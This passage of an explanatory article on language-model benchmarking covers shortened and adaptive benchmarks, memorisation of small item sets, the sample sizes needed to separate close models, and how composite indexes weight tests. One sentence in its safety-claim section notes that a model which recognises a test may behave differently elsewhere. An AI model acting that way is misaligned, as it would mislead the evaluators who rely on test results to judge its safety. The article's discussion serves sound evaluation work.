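where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each score 80% would match on 68% of items by chance. If they actually match on 84%, their similarity is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

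Almost every method had larger errors on targets less similar to the sources. For the simple regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW showed the same pattern, but the plain average did not. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items beat the plain average of 100 items overall but did worse on the least similar models.

### Tests on later models

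Rubinstein and colleagues argue that splitting models by date is more realistic than splitting them by score. Their source models came out before 13 January 2024 and their target models after it. This split produced the MMLU errors given earlier, 1.07 points for DISCO and 3.45 for a random sample. When they redrew the old and new models five times, the average errors were 1.25 points for DISCO and 2.85 for a random sample.

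Splitting models by date is a hard test only if the later models are really different from the earlier ones. These probably weren't, because DISCO ranked them as well as it ranked randomly chosen target models, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.99 in both cases. The researchers therefore also split the models by score.

| Source models | Target models | Spearman, random items | Spearman, DISCO |
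|---|---|---|---|
| Random 90% | The other 10% | 0.921 | 0.986 |
| Weakest 90% | Strongest 10% | 0.898 | 0.981 |
| Weakest 50% | Strongest 30% | 0.874 | 0.892 |

DISCO kept its advantage when the targets were only slightly stronger than the best source model, but lost most of it in the last row, where even the weakest target was 8.2 points above the best source. Rubinstein and colleagues consider such a gap unrealistic because early versions of a new model are often worse than the best existing models, and because an occasional full evaluation keeps the gap small.

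That is a fair reply for a developer who often tests its own models, but it is less convincing for an outsider who wants to test a new leading model and has full results only from older open models.

Rank correlations also don't show the main failure, because a regression that moves every prediction halfway towards the average leaves the models in the same order. In the last row of the table, DISCO's random forest would have predicted every target's score at least 8 points too low, yet it ranked the targets slightly better than random items did.

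Hofmann and colleagues, who developed the adaptive test, fitted its item parameters on 102 models, leaving out the six they tested and close relatives of those six. This makes their evaluation a fair check of how the test works on unfamiliar models. It doesn't show how the test works on stronger ones, because they tested versions of the six saved during training, many of which are much weaker than a finished model. In a simulated training run, the most useful HellaSwag items changed from very easy to very hard. The test could run out of items hard enough to measure a model stronger than all 102.

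*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) responds directly to the criticism. Its method groups items on which earlier models had identical results. It assumes a new model will do about equally well on groups with similar results, and updates its estimate of the model's performance after each answer. It then picks the item that should reduce the uncertainty most. The test stops when the estimate is steady and its 95% interval is narrower than a width the user sets.

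The hard version of the experiment used the ten best models as targets and discarded the next 20%. The table compares each method's error with the error from simply averaging scores on random items. Its results are based on right-or-wrong scores, with half of the remaining models as sources.

| Benchmark | BayesAME | AIPW | Regression across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 16% lower | 10% lower | 4.9 times as high |
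| MMLU-Pro | 17% lower | 16% lower | 14.9 times as high |
| BBH | 27% lower | 21% lower | 8.5 times as high |
| ARC Challenge | 31% lower | 29% lower | 6.2 times as high |
| MuSR | 24% lower | 20% lower | 4.1 times as high |
| IFEval | 10% lower | 6% lower | 7.2 times as high |

The results show that a method can reliably beat the plain average on stronger models. They also confirm that a regression across models fails badly there, and that AIPW gets most of the available gain. On four of the six benchmarks, the source models had identical results on too many items, so BayesAME picked its items at random and its advantage came entirely from how it adjusted the scores.

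Careful selection helped more when the scores were the probabilities a model gave to the right answers. With these scores, it reduced the error on stronger models by up to 16% compared with the same method on random items. But evaluators can't always get these probabilities for commercial models.

The error measure in the table covers every sample size up to the full benchmark and gives large samples more weight. For the plain average, half of the total comes from samples larger than half the benchmark. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to results with 50 or 100 items.

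Defenders of shortened benchmarks have shown that these can work on new models that are similar to old ones or slightly stronger. For much stronger models, the evidence supports using a random sample of questions with a modest correction, close to what Zhang, Dorner and Hardt recommended.

### Small sets are easier to memorise

If a shortened benchmark always uses the same published items, a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model that would otherwise score 70% has memorised 20 items. It would have passed about 14 of them anyway, so it gains about six right answers. That adds 6 points to its score on a 100-item test, but only 0.04 points on the 14,000 items of MMLU.

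The danger comes from training on the chosen items in particular. If 20% of all MMLU items leaked at random, the model's expected gain would be 6 points on both the shortened test and the full one.

Weighting can make the problem worse. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* found that in a set of 1,000 anchor points for MMLU-Pro, the 100 with the most weight represented half of the benchmark. A model that memorised those 100 items could raise its estimated score from 70% to about 85%.

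Leaks can also affect which items a method chooses, because an item that earlier models had memorised looks easy in their results. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) avoids this by using only the text of the prompts to select items. An evaluator can also draw a new random sample for each round of tests, as long as all the models being compared get the same sample.

### Models one point apart

Leading models often differ by a point or less, and even a good short test can't rank them reliably. An average error of 2 points, as in *tinyBenchmarks*, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points if the errors are normal. If the errors on two models are also unrelated, a model that is truly one point better will score higher only 61% of the time. With DISCO's error of 1.07 points, the figure rises to 70%.

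Suppose two models would get 70% and 71%, and their results differ on 15% of items. If both answer the same *n* random items, the earlier formula $\sqrt{(d-g^2)/n}$ gives the standard error of the gap, with *d* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.01. For the gap to be 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold, the test needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(d-g^2)}{g^2} = \frac{3.84 \times (0.15 - 0.0001)}{0.0001} \approx 5{,}800$$

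items. The number falls quickly as the gap grows.

| Gap | Items needed if results differ on 15% | Items needed if results differ on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,800 | 11,500 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 2,900 |
| 3 points | 640 | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 230 | 460 |

Even 5,800 items would be too few for a dependable test, because the observed gap will vary around one point and fall below the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 11,800 items. If each model were tested on its own random sample, even a 50% chance would require about 16,000 items per model.

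Fewer items are needed to tell only which model would score higher on the full benchmark. For MMLU, the number needed falls from 5,800 to about 4,100, because the sample is a large part of the benchmark's 14,000 items. But many benchmarks have only a few hundred items, and running all of them would still not show which model is better at that kind of task.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* measured how far apart two models' scores must be for a shortened benchmark to rank them the same way as the full one at least 80% of the time. With ten items, no method ranked models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro that consistently. Doing so for models 2 points apart took about 250 items, and at that size random sampling worked about as well as careful selection.

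Models of the same size are harder to separate because their scores are closer. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. No method could reliably rank those pairs with 25 items. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

### When to use a shortened set and when to refit it

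A shortened set that relies on earlier models is reasonably safe for fine-tuned versions of those models, checkpoints saved during training, and new models of similar strength from familiar families. The new model's score on the chosen items should also fall within the range of the source models' scores on the same items. If either condition fails, an evaluator should use a random sample, with AIPW or a similar correction if earlier results are available.

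A new benchmark has no earlier results to use. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that this is especially a problem for adaptive tests, and proposes a way to tell during a run whether there are enough answers, without knowing the items' difficulty in advance.

These rules follow from the evidence:

- Run a few hundred random items alongside the chosen ones. With 400 random items and a score near 70%, the plain average should be within about 4.5 points of the full score. If the shortened set's estimate is further away than that, don't trust it.
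- Run the full benchmark from time to time, especially on a model that scores higher than every source model or comes from an unfamiliar family. Refit if the prediction misses by clearly more than it did in the original tests.
- Include the strongest available models when refitting. Rubinstein and colleagues put a full MMLU run of a 32-billion-parameter model at about 8.5 hours on one GPU. Running 385 source models from scratch took about 3,300 hours, which DISCO would save only after testing 389 new models. Public results can avoid much of that cost.
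- After changing the items, rerun any older models that will appear in the same comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes a selection method that picks more nearly the same items each time than its competitors do, which would reduce the number of new answers needed.
- To choose between models that are a point or two apart, give both the same few thousand items, or the full benchmark if it is smaller.

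## Which benchmarks should one run?

The number of benchmarks that correlation lets one skip depends on the decision. A company can tolerate an error of several points in a predicted score when it is replacing an old model with a far stronger one, but usually not when it is choosing between two leading models.

Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.95, and each correlates at 0.5 with C. If two benchmarks correlate with a third at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and with each other at $r_{12}$, together they explain this share of the variation in the third:

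$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

Benchmarks A and C explain 90% of the variation in B, so an evaluator who drops B loses about 10% of that variation. A and B explain only 26% of the variation in C, so dropping C loses about 74%. B is the obvious one to drop, unless the evaluator has no use for what C measures. For example, the 74% loss doesn't matter if C tests translation and the model will only ever write English.

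Keeping all three creates a different problem, because an average with equal weights double-counts whatever A and B share. The table shows how closely three possible averages of standardised scores would correlate with each benchmark.

| Average | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, a third each | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| A and C, half each | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| A and B a quarter each, C half | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

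The last row shows that choosing benchmarks is a separate decision from weighting them. An evaluator can run near-duplicates and still give them the combined weight of one benchmark.

### Ranking models of very different strength

Correlation justifies the largest savings here. In the earlier example of range restriction, a score is the sum of a shared ability and a benchmark-specific part with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows how often the average score on several such benchmarks would rank two models correctly by ability, if scores are jointly normal.

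| Benchmarks averaged | Abilities vary widely (standard deviation 10) | Abilities are similar (standard deviation 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 76% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% |
| 8 | 96% | 86% |

One benchmark does better on the varied models than eight do on the similar ones. To roughly rank models that differ widely in age or size, one or two cheap, broad tests are enough, as long as few of the models score near zero or near the maximum. Old tests are often good for this, even if the newest models score near the maximum on them.

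Instruction following and work with very long documents still need their own tests, because their scores correlate weakly with those on most other benchmarks.

### Choosing between two leading models for a job

Correlation between benchmarks does little to justify skipping some of them when the models being compared have similar overall scores. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, but their scores on individual tests differed by more than one point.

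| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 46% | 42% |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) | 68% | 64% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work on a command line) | 59% | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (research-level physics) | 61% | 72% |

A physics group and a software company could reasonably choose different models from this table, although some of the gaps between scores may be due to chance. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 6 points.

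Kimi K3.1 Pro is an even clearer case. It scored only 46 on the composite index but 67% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest score of any model. A buyer who needed a model for command-line work and looked only at the index would have passed it over.

Weighting a composite for a particular job can make it more relevant. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, with weights based on how often each ability appears in the profession's real tasks. Its Finance & Accounting Index gives 30% of its weight to agentic knowledge work, such as building spreadsheets, and 25% to business knowledge.

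Even a profession's index averages over many employers, so the best evidence is how both models perform on the same few hundred of the buyer's own tasks. The buyer should also test the effort setting they would pay for. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at about an eighth of the cost of Opus 5.5 at its highest effort.

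### Comparing training runs

Before training a large model, developers often train small ones to make choices such as which of two collections of text to use. These small models differ from each other much less than public models do, so correlations between benchmarks across public models are weak evidence of which benchmark will help with such choices.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose comparing benchmarks by their ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few saved versions, also divided by the average. If the models' scores range from 30% to 36% and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points near the end of training, the ratio is about 12.

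One test of the signal-to-noise ratio used models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each benchmark, the test measured how often small models, with 60 million to 750 million parameters, ranked two collections in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, this share had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Signal alone and noise alone both predicted it poorly.

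Using more questions did not always help. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios ranked the collections correctly 2.6 percentage points more often than all 57 did. Heineman and colleagues tested every possible number of subjects, and 16 is only one of them, so part of the gain may be luck. They also suggest that a low ratio can be a sign of faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected there by chance, so this is weak evidence.

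Changing how a test is scored made a bigger difference. Small models get almost every hard mathematics problem wrong, so their percentage of correct answers is mostly noise. Heineman and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length and expressed in bits per byte. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two collections in the same order as models with a billion.

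| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval | 74% | 96% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73% | 73% |

With the usual score, small models' results on MATH and GSM8K were no better than a coin toss at predicting which large model would do better. Scoring by the probability of correct answers raised the accuracy to 90% for MATH, but the large models were scored the same way. The 90% therefore measures how well small models' results predict which large model will find correct answers more probable, which isn't quite the same as which will solve more problems.

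A third improvement was to average a model's scores over its last few saved versions instead of using only the final one. On the average of all 30 benchmarks, this raised the share of correct rankings from 68.9% to 71.3%.

A developer using small runs to choose between candidates can drop a benchmark that is too noisy to separate them, even if no other benchmark measures the same thing. The benchmark is still worth running on the finished large model, which may be good enough for it to give useful results.

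### Supporting a safety claim

Correlations between benchmarks can't show that a model is safe enough to release, because that depends on how often the model does something harmful, and correlations ignore the level of scores. Predicted scores can't show it either. BenchPress's 90% intervals are typically 27 points wide, while a safety claim may depend on whether a failure happens in 1% or 3% of cases.

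Shortening the test is risky for the same reason. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 random items have a 37% chance of showing no failure at all. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so it takes about 300 clean trials to support a claim of less than 1%, and about 3,000 for less than 0.1%. Even this covers only situations like those in the test, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere.

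Evaluators can still use correlation to decide which test to run first. If the same models tend to fail a cheap test and an expensive one, an evaluator can start with the cheap one and stop if the result is bad, but a good result doesn't justify skipping the expensive one.

Averaging scores across hazards is also dangerous, because a high score on one hazard can hide a failure on another. Setting a separate limit for each hazard avoids this.

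### Building a public leaderboard

People use a public leaderboard for many purposes, so no single set of benchmark weights suits them all. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard gave its six benchmarks equal weight. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights and recorded how often a different model came first.

| Random weights | Trials with a different leader |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
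| Somewhat further from equal | 19% |
| Every possible division equally likely | 38% |
| Most of the weight on one or two benchmarks | 63% |

When every division of weight among the benchmarks was equally likely, 23 models came first at least once. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH.

These results cast doubt on whether the top-ranked model is the best, but not on the leaderboard as a whole. The same model still ranked first in 62% of the trials, and a rank of 441st is within the top tenth. Many entries are near-copies of one another, so some changes at the top may have replaced a model with one almost identical to it.

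The choice of benchmarks mattered too. Sha and Zhao compared the full ranking with rankings from smaller sets.

| Benchmarks kept | Kendall's tau with full ranking | Model pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|
| Best four: IFEval, BBH, MATH, MMLU-Pro | 0.943 | 97% |
| Three chosen for low overlap: IFEval, MATH, MuSR | 0.837 | 92% |
| Worst four | 0.764 | 88% |

The four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking include both BBH and MMLU-Pro, which correlate at 0.96, because the full ranking also counts both. A set chosen to match an existing ranking will reproduce its double counting, so a high tau doesn't show that the set captures the most differences between models. The three benchmarks with low overlap capture more of these differences, but ranking models by them keeps only five of the original top ten in the top ten.

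Double counting can also shift models by many places in smaller tables. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* ranked 51 models by their average score on 12 tests of visual and spatial understanding, then merged each of the two most similar pairs of tests into a single column and ranked the models again. Twenty-two models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o rose nine places, and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine. The audit doesn't claim the new ranking is correct, because merging tests is also a choice about how to weight them.

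### The ceiling on a composite

Even ideal weights can't make one number represent two benchmarks that disagree. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be standardised scores with correlation *r*, and let the composite be $w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$ with positive weights. Its correlation with the first benchmark is

$$\frac{w_1 + w_2 r}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 r}}$$

and swapping the weights gives its correlation with the second. More weight on one benchmark raises the composite's correlation with it and lowers the other. The lower of the two is therefore as high as possible when the weights are equal, and then both are

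$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

Adding more benchmarks to the composite can't raise this limit. Any score's correlations with $s_1$ and $s_2$ sum to at most $\sqrt{2+2r}$, so they can't both exceed half of that, which is the same limit.

| Pair | Correlation | Ceiling | Model pairs ordered alike at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH and MMLU-Pro | 0.96 | 0.99 | 95% |
| MATH and MuSR, all models | 0.50 | 0.87 | 83% |
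| Two unrelated benchmarks | 0 | 0.71 | 75% |
| MATH and MuSR, 188 selected models | −0.64 | 0.42 | 64% |

The figures are approximate because the formula uses Pearson correlations and Sha and Zhao applied it to Spearman correlations. A composite score loses almost no information when its component benchmarks are redundant, but readers need the separate scores when the benchmarks conflict.

### Variety and stability

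*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a composite benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some composites average scores across tasks, while others use only each task's ranking of the models, often through win rates, as Perlitz and colleagues do for their aggregate reference.

Zhang and Hardt illustrate a strange consequence of counting wins with an example in which models P, Q and R are ranked on nine tasks before a fourth model, S, is added.

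| Tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after adding S |
|---|---|---|
| Four | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| Three | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| Two | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie with ten wins each, and R has seven. Q beats S on all nine tasks and P beats S on six, so adding S puts Q ahead of P by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of P, Q and R on each task stays the same. (Zhang and Hardt give P 17 wins, a slip that doesn't affect the overall ranking.)

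A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no way of combining rankings avoids every such problem. The method can't satisfy all of these conditions at once:

- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method works for any set of rankings the tasks might produce.

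The theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, but they have a similar weakness. If half of a task's answer key becomes random, the expected gaps between models halve. The models keep the same order on that task, but it now has half as much influence on the average.

Zhang and Hardt measured how far such irrelevant changes could move the overall ranking in 18 composites, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more a composite's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could move. A composite made of copies of one task would be perfectly stable and have no variety, while one made of random rankings would have the most variety and the least stability. None of the 18 had a better trade-off between variety and stability than a straight line between these extremes.

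The measure describes the largest change the researchers could produce, so ordinary changes would usually have less effect. Still, dropping redundant benchmarks leaves a more varied set, and the overall ranking will probably depend more on arbitrary details of scoring and weighting. A buyer who knows what the job requires can set the weights to match. A public leaderboard can at least publish the score on every benchmark and report how often the top model changes under other reasonable weights.

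### How a current index chooses its tests

The current version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026 and weights four categories equally.

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks or questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% | 91 |
| | AutomationBench-AA (work across several office apps) | 5% | 657 |
| | GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 5% | 100 |
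| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 |
| | CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 40 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (recalling facts without inventing them) | 15% | 3,000 |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 |

Artificial Analysis chooses tests that resemble real use and still leave the best models room to improve. It also prefers tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes them harder to train for. The weight given to these private tests was 20% in the summer of 2026, and rose to 40% in September and 60% in October.

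*The Measure of All Measures* rates benchmarks on how hard they are, how clearly they separate models, and how diverse they are in topic and language. However, topic is a poor guide to whether benchmarks overlap, since MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects rank models almost identically.

How far open-weight models trail the leader depends on which benchmarks the index includes. With the new selection, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up a quarter of the index, account for about 7 of those 12 points. The version 5 figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its developer had not yet released the weights.

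Many of the most heavily weighted tests are small. Science has a quarter of the weight but only 110 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, the choice of tasks gives a model's index score a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, which uses ratings instead of percentages. Comparisons between models are more precise because all models are tested on the same tasks, but a one-point lead could still easily be luck.

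A benchmark's influence on an index depends on how its scores are scaled as well as on its stated weight. AA-Briefcase, which has a stated weight of 15% in Artificial Analysis's index, compares models' work in pairs and calculates Elo ratings, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 200 points on AA-Briefcase adds 1.5 points to a model's index score. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that effect without changing the stated weight.

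### Reasons to keep a redundant benchmark

Near-duplicate benchmarks help to average out noise. Suppose two tests of the same ability each have a reliability of 0.7 among the models on a shortlist, and their errors are unrelated. Their average has a reliability of 0.82, and the share of model pairs ranked in the right order rises from 82% to 86%. Doubling the number of questions in one test would reduce random error about as much, but it would not reduce errors caused by the test's format or marking. A second test with a different format can reduce those errors as well.

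A near-duplicate benchmark can also reveal leaked questions. If benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.95 and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting B from A gives a typical error of about 3 points. A model that scores 10 points above its predicted score on B would stand out. The method works best if one of the benchmarks is private. A different prompt or training on similar tasks could also cause the gap, so it isn't proof of a leak.

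Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise warn that a benchmark can still be worth running even if its scores are predictable. Running it can show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data. They add that benchmark results influence what developers improve.

This last point is probably the strongest reason to keep some redundancy. The correlation between A and B was measured when developers had reason to do well on both. If everyone stops running B, developers can gain by training for A alone. Suppose this raises scores on A by amounts that are unrelated to ability and have a standard deviation of 5 points across models. In the example above, the correlation would fall from 0.95 to about 0.85 across models of widely varying ability, and from 0.63 to 0.38 among models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 3 points.

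Nobody would notice this without running B, so an evaluator who drops a benchmark should still run it on a few new models each year, preferably without announcing which benchmark or when.

### When to retire a benchmark

The clearest reason to retire a benchmark is that it no longer separates the models being compared. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September for this reason. It had dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 in January. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that leading models had largely mastered these three by then. AIME 2025 had been in the index for only five months.

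GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are also the first two tests in the cheap probe set that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose from scores up to May 2026. Both can still separate weak models from strong ones, but they are now of little use for ranking the leading models.

Whether to retire a test depends on how the index combines scores. In an average with fixed weights, a test that every leading model passes takes up weight without helping to distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still lists MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag beside FrontierCode and OSWorld 2.0. The Epoch Capabilities Index can use them all because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty. An easy test hardly affects the estimate of a strong model's capability, but it helps to estimate a weak model's.

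Sometimes only part of a benchmark needs replacing. Sha and Zhao found that the effective dimensionality of SWE-bench Verified fell by 28% as the agents' average success rate rose from 25% to 66%. There was no such decline among 70 tasks on which the spread of results had barely changed. The benchmark seemed to be narrowing at least partly because many of its tasks had become easy, which is a reason to replace those tasks and keep the rest.

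Removing easy questions without adding new ones makes a benchmark cheaper to run, but it can widen the gap between two models' scores without making the models easier to tell apart. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis uses only 40, excluding those that seven leading models solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 11 points on these 40. If both models would pass the other 30, the lead on all 70 would be about 6 points, but the random error would shrink in the same proportion. Using only 40 questions also gives physics 1.75 times as much influence on the index at the same stated weight, which is the sort of irrelevant change that Zhang and Hardt describe.

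When a test is retired from a composite, new scores are no longer directly comparable with older ones. Artificial Analysis delayed updates to its index in 2026 to keep it stable while several major models came out. With version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index that tracks models over time on one scale. A smaller organisation can run the old and new tests on the same models before switching. It can also keep running a test after removing it from the composite, as Artificial Analysis does with IFBench, a test of instruction following.
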